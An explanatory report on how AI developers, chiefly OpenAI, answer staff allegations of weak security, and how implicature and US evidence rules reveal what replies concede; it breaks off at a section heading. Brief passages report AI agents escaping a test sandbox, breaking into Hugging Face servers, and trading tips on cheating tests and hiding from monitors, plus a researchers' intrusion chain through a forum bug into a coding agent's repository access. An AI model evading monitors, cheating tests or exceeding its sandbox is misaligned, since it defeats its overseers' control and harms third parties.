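# How AI developers answer security allegations by their own staff, and what the answers concede

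## Security allegations by AI lab staff and how companies answer them

Since 2024, current and former employees of AI companies have said publicly that their employers guard their technology badly, and the companies have responded. In November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told Reuters that staff had warned its leaders for years about controls so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get at sensitive technology fairly easily. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, answered that protecting the company's technology, data and people "is a responsibility we take seriously", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). In that statement, she did not say whether the controls were lax. OpenAI also gave some details about where it keeps its code, but outsiders cannot easily check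 them.

A security allegation is a specific claim by a current or former employee that the company's security is or was deficient. A rebuttal is any public reply by the company, even one that doesn't deny the claim.

### What there is to take, and who might take it

An AI company's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the files that store them can run the model on other machines, outside the company's control.

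Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and design details that help a rival build a comparable model without the weights. They are harder to protect than weights because they can leak through a research note, a chat message or an employee who changes jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, named both weights and algorithmic secrets in an internal memo. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he later described the company's security as "egregiously insufficient" against theft of either by foreign actors.

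Companies also hold customer data, such as logs of users' conversations, and internal communications, where staff discuss research and plans. In September 2026, independent security researchers told The New York Times that they had found bugs that exposed OpenAI employees' messages, and others that would have exposed the company's code and users' chat logs (reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). A company may keep these things in different systems under different controls, so it can truthfully say that no customer data leaked even when research notes did.

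Widmann listed the likely attackers as insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Insiders start with legitimate access, criminals mostly want something to sell or hold to ransom, and states may want the technology itself and can wait for it. The categories overlap because a state can recruit an insider. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture, and that a court filing describes him using an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors would have to prove these accusations. OpenAI confirmed dismissing some members of its insider-risk team, whose job includes preventing staff from taking model weights, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI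 Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*.

### Why outsiders cannot see for themselves

Stealing a model's weights means copying them, so the product keeps working and customers notice nothing. Any traces the thief leaves are in access logs, which the company holds. The company also cannot simply publish a full account of its defences, because attackers could use it.

Outsiders have two ways to check a lab's security, and each gives only partial evidence. One is to break in. Researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, took less than 72 hours to get from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to its monorepo, a single repository that holds most of a company's projects. They chained two critical vulnerabilities to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts, then used one employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reach the code. They proposed one harmless change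 there and stopped (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). This is unusually good evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's recollection or on a statement from OpenAI. But Hacktron did not read the source code or test how much further it could go, so it showed a way into the repository but not to the model weights.

Outside reviewers can also come in at the company's invitation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company then brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI's terms limited the review to roughly the week of the breach, left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and allowed a few days on site, according to Nolan (2026),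 in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that reviewers in this position have to weigh how hard they press against the risk of losing access. Krueger did not accuse these reviewers of going easy, but a reader cannot tell whether a clean finding covers the whole incident or only the part the company chose to show.

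### Kinds of allegation, and what would prove them

Most of the claims that staff have made fall under four heads, and each needs its own sort of proof.

Weak access controls are the clearest case. OpenAI employees complained that anybody who could open the company's code could also see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. A record of who held which permissions on a given date would settle whether this was true, as would a demonstration like Hacktron's. An employee's own experience is decent evidence about the files they opened, but weaker evidence about files they never tried to open. It may also be out of date, because the company may have changed its controls since the employee left.

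Someone who alleges an undisclosed incident has to show that the event happened, that the company knew of it by a certain date, and that it failed to tell people who should have heard. In the case of DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found evidence for the first two points. Over about two months, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there, trading tips on how to cheat in tests and hide from human monitors. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors from addresses tied to OpenAI looked at the site, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. It is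 less clear whether OpenAI failed to tell everyone who should have heard, because the European Commission said that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The incident may have been undisclosed to the public but not to every regulator. Although this case involved misbehaving agents rather than theft, someone alleging a concealed theft would have to show the same three things.

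When staff say that managers ignored a warning, the best proof is the warning itself, with its date and recipients, and a record of what happened next. The New York Times saw emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The emails show that executives received the warning, but the claim that OpenAI added no security protocols relies on the workers' account. More evidence would be needed to show that the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in some months later.

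Retaliation for raising security concerns is the hardest allegation to prove because it depends on the employer's motive. The order of events can help, as can evidence that the person who decided on the dismissal knew of the concerns. Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, claims that the company ignored his repeated warnings about vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop (2025), he received a verbal warning in November 2024 and lost his job in April 2025, with poor performance as the stated reason. These dates are consistent with either retaliation or dismissal for poor performance.

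Baig sued Meta under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud and breaches of securities rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains that a federal magistrate judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of that sort. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Baig may be able to try again. The judge did not rule on whether WhatsApp was secure. The law may not protect even an employee who lost a job for reporting a real vulnerability.

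### Where replies appear, and who writes them

Companies most often reply through a spokesperson's brief statement to a reporter. The press office wants the statement short, and the newspaper decides how much of it to print. Reprints can omit it entirely, as in Business Standard's copy of the New York Times story, which has no reply from OpenAI. An AI-generated summary above The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes OpenAI's position as a commitment to safety and prompt action on reported problems.

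When a company answers allegations in a post on X, it chooses all the wording, and no reporter is there to ask a follow-up question. OpenAI answered this way after the wiki incident. It called the incident an instance of misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, but did not say what it had known or when. It also denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, though the employees had spoken of executives, not lawyers. In October 2026, OpenAI again used X to defend dismissing three safety researchers, who said the company had put corporate interests before safety. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson had earlier sent CBS News a statement about mishandled information, which the broadcaster published in *OpenAI parts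 ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

A company announcement can answer an allegation without mentioning it. *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced a "security sprint" with outside researchers on 2 November 2026, one day before Reuters published its account of the staff warnings. Reporters normally ask for comment before they publish, so OpenAI may have chosen the timing deliberately, though nothing public establishes that.

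Legislators can ask harder questions than reporters, by letter or by calling executives to testify. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August 2026 about the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July, and received an answer three weeks later. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for, but he also read it as revealing significant security errors, including improper sandboxing (isolation of software from other systems). This is the description of a critic with legislation to promote, but the written answer to his list of questions still gave him more information than a one-line statement would have.

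In court, a company's lawyers write the reply, often as a motion to dismiss, which typically argues that the law offers no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true. Meta could win with that argument without contesting any of the claims about WhatsApp's security. Meta was blunter outside court. Carl Woog, WhatsApp's vice-president for global communications, wrote of "distorted claims" from a man fired for poor performance, in an email quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*.

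Companies do not publish their drafts, so any account of who contributes what to a statement is partly guesswork. The security team knows the facts and has reason to withhold detail. Lawyers look for sentences that a plaintiff or regulator could later quote, and the press office has to produce something that reads well in a news story. Sometimes a security chief speaks directly. When The New York Times reported in July 2024 on a 2023 breach at OpenAI, Matt Knight, then the company's head of security, said that OpenAI had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT" (The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024).

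OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists breaches of security policy among the things staff should report. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of potential violations, so a complaint about the security team's work may go to that same team. The policy forbids retaliation and allows anonymous reports.

### What each side stands to gain or lose

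Dismissed employees have an obvious motive to describe the dismissal as unjust. Many also know only their own part of the company and may be unaware of a control that another team runs. But staff who own shares in their employer also have a financial motive not to complain publicly, because they lose money if an allegation lowers the company's value. The sums have become large. Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that when Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, its staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day.

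Employees who speak up also risk being identified and punished. OpenAI's security team feeds news stories about the company's internal affairs into a version of ChatGPT that can search employees' Slack messages and email for the likely source, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relies on a report in The Information. It is unclear whether this has caught anyone, but it helps explain why so many of the allegations come from unnamed people, whose motives and vantage point readers cannot assess. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't measure how likely an employee who complains is to face retaliation, and a high share is to be expected if most people complain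 internally first.

Frankly admitting weak security is expensive for an AI company, first because of its customers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November 2026 that business customers supply most of its revenue, and such customers hand over confidential material. Share listings are also at stake. Brockman expected OpenAI to be ready for one in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Two months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out 2026, citing the work still to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). An admission could also lead regulators to act, give rivals a selling point and show attackers where to look. The risk from attackers is a respectable reason for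 vagueness, but it makes a guarded reply hard to interpret, because companies with good defences and companies with bad ones would both have cause to give it.

### Exchanges from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Allegation | Company's reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner says that a security memo was a major reason for his dismissal | OpenAI does not respond to a request for comment | Transformer |
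| July 2024 | The New York Times reports a 2023 breach at OpenAI | Knight cites years of investment in security | The Star |
| September 2025 | Baig sues Meta over ignored warnings and retaliation | Woog cites poor performance and "distorted claims" | Bloomberg Law |
| March 2026 | Baig's retaliation claim comes before a judge | Meta wins dismissal, without prejudice | Bloomberg Law |
| September 2026 | Unnamed staff say executives pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki incident | OpenAI denies that its lawyers pressured staff | Nolan |
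| September 2026 | Two employees say executives ignored warnings about monitoring | OpenAI states its commitment to safety and prompt action | The Straits Times |
| October 2026 | Three dismissed researchers say OpenAI put corporate interests before safety | OpenAI cites a "breach of trust" | ABC News |
| November 2026 | Five people describe years of staff warnings about lax controls | Widmann says OpenAI takes protection seriously | AsiaOne |

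## How to tell an admission from a silence

Companies rarely confirm or deny a whole allegation. They answer some parts and leave others unanswered, so a reader who asks only whether the company denied the story will often be misled. Comparing the allegation with the reply point by point works better.

### Matching the reply to the allegation

The first step is to split the allegation into claims that could be true or false independently. The staff warnings about OpenAI that AsiaOne carried in November 2026 contain at least four: that employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security, that anybody with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, and that outsiders could get hold of sensitive information with relative ease. The claim about the code could be true and the claim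 about outsiders false if, for instance, OpenAI was very good at keeping strangers off its network.

The next step is to match each sentence of the reply to one of these claims, though some sentences match none of them. Widmann said that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that it invested heavily in security. Both statements could be true whether or not the controls were lax. The second is a general assurance, meaning a statement that the company takes security seriously, with no checkable fact about the allegation.

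Each claim then gets one of four marks. It is denied if the company says it is false, and expressly admitted if the company says it is wholly or partly true. It is impliedly admitted if the company does not state it, but it must be true, or a reader may reasonably infer it, if the reply is accurate and cooperative. Otherwise, it is unanswered. Companies often deny a narrower claim than the one staff made, which leaves the rest of the allegation unanswered.

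Qualifiers can limit a statement's scope ("much of", "customer data"), its time ("now", "currently") or the knowledge behind it ("no evidence that", "not aware of"). OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sat in separate repositories with strict access controls, which leaves open where the rest sat. Three people had also complained that changes to internal testing tools did not always go through regular security reviews. OpenAI answered that it currently carries out such reviews periodically, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). A company can truthfully say that regardless of what it did two years ago. To find the qualifier that matters, a reader can remove each one in turn and check whether the company would then have to defend a larger claim.

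A qualifier in a news report may come from the reporter rather than the company. "Much of" and "currently" both come from reporters' paraphrases, and OpenAI's own wording may have been tighter or looser. Even direct quotations may not be exact. AsiaOne quotes Widmann as calling the protection of technology, data and people "a responsibility we take seriously and a matter of national importance". Radar Digital's quotation begins "We take seriously the responsibility to protect our technology" and has nothing about national importance. Radar Digital also publishes in Portuguese and Spanish, so her words may have been translated into another language and back. Close reading is only worthwhile when the text is close to what the company sent, such as its own post or a long quotation in the original story.

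### Entailment, presupposition and implicature

The mark "implied" causes the most trouble, because a sentence can imply something in several ways, some much firmer than others.

An answer concedes a claim most firmly when it entails the claim, meaning that the answer cannot be true if the claim is false. Suppose a company announces that it has cut the number of people with access to its weights from 300 to 40. It has not said outright that 300 people had access, but it cannot deny this without retracting the announcement.

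A presupposition is an assumption built into a sentence. The usual test is to negate the sentence and see whether the assumption remains. "We have stopped keeping research notes on Slack" and "we have not stopped keeping research notes on Slack" both presuppose that the company kept them there. Words like "stop", "still", "again" and "continue" often introduce presuppositions. When Widmann promised that OpenAI would "keep strengthening" its defences, she took for granted that the strengthening had already begun. This is a tiny admission, since even a company with excellent defences might be improving them.

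Implicature is what a speaker suggests without stating it. In *Logic and Conversation*, the classic account, the philosopher Grice (1975) argued that people normally cooperate in conversation. They expect each other to give as much information as the purpose requires, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to be relevant and to be clear. When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, the listener looks for an unstated thought that would make it cooperative.

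Grice's best-known example is a reference letter. A teacher writes about a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader assumes that the teacher is willing to cooperate, because otherwise he would not have written at all. The teacher also knows the pupil's abilities, having taught him, and knows that the reader wants more than this. The reader therefore concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to write it down.

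A press statement about heavy investment in security, sent in answer to a question about lax access controls, looks a lot like that letter, but the same reasoning is less reliable here for two reasons. A press office has a motive to write even when it does not want to cooperate, because otherwise the story will report that the company did not respond. The spokesperson also may not know what the security team knows. Grice himself noticed that quarrels fit poorly with the idea of talk as a kind of contract, and an exchange between a company and its accusers is closer to a quarrel than to an ordinary conversation.

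He also described speakers who openly refuse to cooperate, by saying, for example, "my lips are sealed". A company that declines to discuss its security arrangements is opting out, and the refusal by itself implies nothing about those arrangements. Other speakers cannot say more without going beyond their evidence. Someone who is asked where a friend lives and answers "somewhere in the South of France" implies that he does not know the town. A company that says "We are still investigating" may likewise be implying that it does not yet know more.

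The most useful property of an implicature is that the speaker can cancel it. If a company could add "but that isn't so" without contradicting itself, it has at most hinted at the claim. "We invest heavily in security, and the weaknesses those employees describe never existed" is consistent, so the first half alone doesn't admit the weaknesses. "We cut access from 300 people to 40, and 300 people never had access" is a contradiction, so the first half does admit that 300 people had access. Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, lists cancellability among several properties that help to identify an implicature and warns that none of them is a fail-safe test. Bottyan, in an overview of Grice's theory, argues that cancellability is the only one of Grice's six properties that works in practice. It is usually enough for reading a rebuttal.

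What a company hints at by its silence may also be vague. Grice pointed out that several explanations may each make a remark cooperative, and that the implicature is then only that at least one of them is true. If a company says nothing about who could open its code, the staff may be right, the company may regard the answer as secret, or the spokesperson may not have known. A reader can infer that one of these explanations holds, but needs other evidence to tell which.

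### The negative pregnant

Lawyers call a denial that implies an admission a "negative pregnant". Project Jurisprudence's *Negative pregnant* (2021) describes it as a denial "pregnant with the admission of the substantial facts" that it does not squarely deny. It typically arises when an allegation contains a specific detail and the defendant denies the allegation word for word. Ang Kaalaman's *Negative Pregnant* (2025), an entry in a Philippine law glossary, gives the example of a defendant who answers "I deny that I owe the plaintiff 500,000 pesos", which leaves open that he owes some other sum.

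Sources differ on how much such a denial concedes. Project Jurisprudence treats it as effectively an admission. Under the simple definition in LSD.Law's *negative pregnant*, the partial denial implies only that the rest of the allegation might be true. This milder reading is the right one for press statements. A court can apply the stronger reading to a defendant because the defendant had a duty to answer the substance of the allegation and a lawyer to help word the answer.

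A company can also deny something that nobody alleged. OpenAI, for example, denied that its lawyers had pressured staff over the wiki incident, but this did not address the staff's claim about executives. Such a denial is not quite a negative pregnant, which repeats the accuser's own wording.

### When the law counts silence as an admission

Under Rule 8(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an allegation in a US federal lawsuit counts as admitted if a party has to answer it and does not deny it, unless it concerns the amount of damages. PastPaperHero's *King Vision Pay Per View, Ltd. v. J.C. Dimitri's Rest., Inc* summarises a 1998 federal case in which the defendants wrote that they neither admitted nor denied certain allegations and demanded "strict proof". The court rejected this answer because a defendant has to admit an allegation, deny it or say that it lacks the knowledge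 to do either. It treated 30 paragraphs as admitted.

Readers of press statements tend to forget the second half of the same federal rule, which treats an allegation as denied or avoided if nobody had to answer it. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 8.04*, a similar state rule, also requires proof of some allegations even when the other side fails to deny them, including those necessary for a divorce. Exceptions like this suggest that the rule is partly meant to keep lawsuits manageable by finding out early what the parties dispute. It doesn't assume that people who stay silent are guilty.

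No law obliges a company to answer a newspaper's questions one by one, so if either half of the rule applies to a press statement, it is the second. Even in court, a company may not have to answer the allegations right away, because a motion to dismiss, such as the one Meta won against Attaullah Baig, postpones the answer.

Rule 801(d)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether one side may use the other's reaction to an accusation as evidence. It covers a statement that the opposing party "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true" (Justia, *Rule 801*). A party can adopt somebody else's statement by saying "yes, that's right", and sometimes by saying nothing. New York State Courts' *8.05 Admission by Adopted Statement*, a guide to that state's similar rule, extends the idea to evasive and equivocal responses, and leaves the trial court to decide in light of all the circumstances.

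The committee that drafted the federal rules explained the theory in its notes, which are printed in the US Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2021). A person who hears an untrue statement about himself would, in some circumstances, protest, so his failure to protest is some evidence that the statement was true. The inference depends on whether people in that position normally would protest, which the committee called a question of "probable human behavior". The committee found the results generally satisfactory in civil cases. In criminal cases it called the inference fairly weak, because a suspect may be silent on a lawyer's advice and because accusers have an unusual opportunity to manufacture evidence.

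Both worries apply to companies and reporters, even in civil matters. Lawyers routinely advise companies to say little. And if silence counted as admission, anyone could produce admissions by sending a long enough list of accusations shortly before a deadline.

When a company does speak, other parts of the rule, set out in the US Code's *Rule 801* (2010), allow an opponent to use statements by anyone the company authorised to speak on the subject, and statements by current employees about matters within their jobs. The opponent does not have to show that the statements are trustworthy. What a spokesperson concedes to a reporter may therefore be used in court years later, apart from any legal penalty for false statements.

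### What later improvements prove

Many companies respond to an allegation by saying that they have since improved. US courts generally refuse to infer from an improvement that things were bad before. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if someone takes measures that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely, the other side may not use those measures to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. Courts have applied this principle to repairs, safety devices, changes in company rules and the dismissal of employees.

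The drafting committee gave two reasons for the rule, according to the US Code. The first is that a repair is consistent with negligence but also with an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The committee quoted Baron Bramwell, an English judge, who in 1869 rejected the idea that because "the world gets wiser as it gets older" it must have been foolish before. The second reason, which the committee found more impressive, is that people would be discouraged from making repairs if repairs counted as confessions. The committee conceded that the first reason would not justify the rule by itself, because a repair is still some evidence of earlier fault.

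Newspaper readers are not bound by the policy, but they might bear it in mind, because a public that treats every announced improvement as proof of guilt gives companies a reason to improve quietly. Readers can also apply Bramwell's point. An AI company's weights may be worth far more this year than last, and the attackers more capable, so controls that were reasonable last year could be too weak now. Widmann offered this sort of explanation when she said that defences would grow "as technology and threats evolve".

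Rule 407 still allows later measures as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that precautions were feasible when the other side disputes it. In *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown* (1961), a case about a plane crash, the court admitted a later redesign of an alternator shaft to show that a safer design was possible. Similarly, a company that restricts access to its weights and keeps releasing models has shown that it can work under the restriction. It may struggle to argue that the restriction would have been unworkable a year earlier, unless its tools or staffing have changed since then.

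The announcement also shows that the earlier arrangement was different, which is often what staff alleged. Whether that arrangement was negligent or caused any harm remains open. Since many security allegations concern a risk, with no known theft, there may be no earlier injury for Rule 407 to apply to.

### "No evidence of access" and "evidence of no access"

A company that says it has "no evidence" of a theft may have searched thoroughly and found nothing, but it may also have searched carelessly, kept no records to search, or never looked. The statement is true in all of these cases, and a company that never looked can most easily make it truthfully. "We investigated and found no evidence" is more informative because it means someone looked, but how much more depends on what records the company kept.

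Evidence of no access is a positive finding that nobody got in. To support that finding for model weights, a company has to know where every full copy is stored, including backups, test clusters and any cloud provider's machines that run the model. In each place, it has to log every successful read, and ideally failed attempts too, and tie each read to a named person or program. If forty people share an account, its log entries can't show which of them read the weights. The logs have to cover the whole period in dispute, which they may not do if the company deletes old ones to save storage. They also have to be stored where the people they cover, including administrators, cannot edit them.

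Someone then has to review the large reads and explain each one. Records of outgoing network traffic provide a second check because a large model's weights fill very big files, although a thief could send them out slowly in pieces. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against a theft when the theft would have been likely to leave a trace.

A company can reasonably hope to establish that nobody copied its model weights last year, but it is hard to see how it could establish that nobody left with its algorithmic secrets. An engineer with permission to read a research note can remember the idea and use it elsewhere. The log then contains only an ordinary read, identical to the reads of colleagues who did nothing wrong.

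### An invented example

Suppose staff at an AI company tell a reporter that hundreds of engineers could copy the weights of its best model. The company replies, "No unauthorised copying of our model weights has occurred."

In one sentence, the staff claim that hundreds of engineers had permission to open the files and that nothing stopped those engineers from copying them elsewhere. The staff do not say that anyone copied the files. The company denies that the files were stolen but does not answer any of the staff's claims.

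The company's flat denial that any copying occurred implies that it has some way of knowing, because Grice's maxims require speakers to have adequate evidence for what they say. The obvious follow-up question is which logs it relied on and how far back they go.

The word "unauthorised" can also narrow a denial. Some copying must be authorised, because a company has to put the weights on many servers to run the model for customers. But if hundreds of engineers have standing permission to copy the files, the company might class a copy made by any of them as authorised. Looser permissions therefore make it easier for the company to truthfully deny unauthorised copying.

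Has the company implied that the staff are right? It could have crushed the story by giving a small number, and did not. Yet it could add "and only twelve people were ever able to copy them" without contradicting itself, so the reply does not commit it to hundreds. The claim stays unanswered, with some grounds for suspicion. Small changes to the reply would alter the result:

| Company's reply | Mark for the staff's claim | Reason |
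|---|---|---|
| "We have no evidence of unauthorised copying" | Unanswered | The company no longer denies even a theft |
| "It is untrue that hundreds of engineers can copy the weights" | Denied for the present, as to the number | Ninety engineers may be able to, or hundreds may have been able to last year |
| "We have since limited access to a small team" | Partly implied | More people had access before, though perhaps not hundreds |
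| "We do not discuss who has access to our weights" | Unanswered | The company has opted out |
| "No more than 20 people have ever been able to copy the weights" | Denied | The sentence covers the number, the ability and the whole period |

### The risk of reading too much into a reply

Readers who look for admissions in this way can go too far and treat every word as a clue. eCampusOntario's textbook unit *10.5 Pragmatics and the Cooperative Principle* notes that listeners often misread a speaker's intentions even when they understand the literal words. Readers of press statements are in a worse position than most listeners because they cannot ask what the speaker meant.

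Readers also rarely see the question the company was answering. A reporter may have sent a dozen points with two hours to respond, or a single vague question. AsiaOne describes Widmann as responding to a question about employees' concerns and their view that management had not acted. If Reuters put it roughly that way, his reply about the security programme as a whole is less evasive than it looks when printed beside a detailed list of weaknesses. Reporters also choose which sentences to print, so the company may have sent a denial that was left out.

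The need to keep security details secret can also be a sound reason for silence, though it is a stronger reason for current arrangements than for old ones. An attacker would gain little from learning how many people had access three years ago under a system the company has since replaced.

Some inferences hold up despite these objections. The safest are those based on what the company's own words entail or presuppose, because a deadline does not change what a sentence means. A deadline may explain careless wording, but the company can correct that the next day. A narrowed denial reliably shows that the larger claim is still open, but not that it is true.

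A company's silence about an allegation becomes meaningful when the usual explanations don't apply. If the company had weeks to respond and published a long statement of its own, neither a short deadline nor a reporter's cuts can explain the omission. If it described one control in detail, secrecy is a less plausible reason for saying nothing about a similar one. Even then, the silence gives readers only a reason to suspect that the claim is true. A missing denial is hardly evidence at all when the response is a two-line quotation in a news story.

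## Replies limited to customer data: OpenAI's 2023 breach

In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details of how the company designed its AI. Executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, and other reporters then asked OpenAI for comment. Most of them passed on the explanation that the company had stayed silent because the intruder had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners.

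### On the record and off it

Most of the story comes from two people who spoke anonymously to The New York Times. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, they said the intruder never reached the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. They also said executives saw no need to announce the breach publicly because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives did not call law enforcement because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known connections to a foreign government, and so no threat to national security.

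OpenAI itself said less. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, quotes a spokesperson's email: "we identified and fixed the underlying issue and continue to invest in security". The spokesperson added that OpenAI had shared this with its board and employees the year before. Fox Business received nearly the same sentence, with "underlying security issue" in place of "underlying issue". The company also told Business Insider that the hacker was a private individual without government affiliation and that the breach had not affected any source code repositories.

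| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The intruder took details of AI designs from staff discussions | Unnamed sources |
| The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its AI | Unnamed sources |
| The intruder took no customer or partner information | Unnamed sources, as the executives' reason for not going public |
| The intruder was a private individual | Unnamed sources, as the executives' belief; OpenAI, to Business Insider |
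| The breach did not affect source code repositories | OpenAI, to Business Insider |
| OpenAI told its board and employees in 2023 | Unnamed sources; OpenAI, to Jackson and Fox Business |
| OpenAI fixed the underlying issue | OpenAI, to Jackson, Fox Business and Business Insider |

The claim that no customer data was taken rests on what two unnamed people said about the executives' reasoning. Other outlets soon dropped that sourcing. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* attributes the claim to the company without quoting anyone, and Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Failed to Report 2023 Hack, No Customer Data Taken*, states it as fact in the headline. Wodecki also says the board decided to keep the breach quiet, whereas Fox Business and Business Insider say the executives did. These are small slips, but they matter to anyone trying to hold OpenAI to its word, because a company can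 disown an anonymous account of its executives' motives more easily than a statement from its spokesperson.

### What the statements concede

OpenAI was responding to a story with three main claims: an intruder had stolen design details, executives had chosen not to tell the public or the FBI, and employees feared the company's security was too weak to keep out a foreign state.

OpenAI conceded the intrusion. Its remark to Business Insider about who the hacker was implies that there was a hacker, and its claim to have fixed the underlying issue implies that there was an issue to fix. The statement to Fox Business goes slightly further than the email to Jackson because it refers to a "security issue", which is a fault in the company's defences, while the "issue" in the email could be almost anything.

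The loss of the design details is a weaker concession. None of the statements to these three outlets confirms or denies that the intruder took them. OpenAI told Business Insider that its code was untouched, which would be an odd thing to stress if it could have said that the intruder took nothing. Haste doesn't explain the missing denial, since Jackson's article appeared four days after the original story. A reader may reasonably infer that the theft happened, but the admission is only implied, because OpenAI could still say that the intruder took nothing of value without contradicting itself.

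The spokesperson said OpenAI had told its board and employees about the breach, but did not claim that it had told anyone else. This concession does the company little harm because anyone can check that it made no announcement before July 2024. The statement is also a mild defence, since it shows that executives did not keep the breach to themselves, but it does not explain why OpenAI decided not to disclose it more widely.

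The denial about repositories does not cover messages, in which employees can describe a model's design without attaching code. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and GitHub, a code-hosting site, AsiaOne reports. They did not say whether the forum in the 2023 breach was on Slack. But if staff wrote up research in forums like that one, an intruder could have learnt a good deal without opening a repository. It is also unclear whether saying that the breach did not "impact" repositories, to use Business Insider's word, means that the intruder could not read them or only that the intruder did not change them.

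OpenAI has not explained how it knew that the intruder was a private individual. If it had a name, the police could have questioned a suspect. Otherwise, it was presumably inferring this from the intruder's methods or behaviour, and a capable intelligence service can imitate an amateur. The claim also became more definite over time. The unnamed sources described a belief that the person had no *known* foreign connections, which is compatible with a brief search that found nothing. By the time OpenAI's version appeared in Business Insider, the hacker had no government affiliation. The company may have learnt more in between, or a reporter may have shortened its answer.

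Even a correct identification would not have ruled out a foreign buyer. Ilia Kolochenko, who leads Platt Law's cybersecurity practice, told Jackson that both mercenaries and state-backed groups were aggressively targeting AI companies. Mercenaries are private individuals or firms, and one with no government ties at the time of a theft can later sell the stolen files to a government.

The amount taken is also unknown, because OpenAI has not said how many posts the intruder read, how long the access lasted or which projects the posts described. SecurityWeek called the breach "relatively insignificant", but added that outsiders had to assume it was no worse than the company had told its employees. Without that assumption, there is no basis for calling it insignificant. The claimed fix would not recover anything already taken.

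Jackson's article also includes OpenAI's reply to a different security complaint. In the same week, a data engineer pointed out that ChatGPT's new Mac app stored users' conversations as plain text, so anyone who got into the computer could read them. OpenAI told Jackson that it had "shipped a new version of the application which encrypts these conversations". Any user with some technical skill could check this by opening the files. The reply identifies the fault and the remedy, while OpenAI's phrase about the breach, "the underlying issue", identifies neither. The replies must differ partly because the app was on customers' machines, where outsiders could inspect it, while the forum was inside OpenAI.

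### Why companies answer in terms of customers

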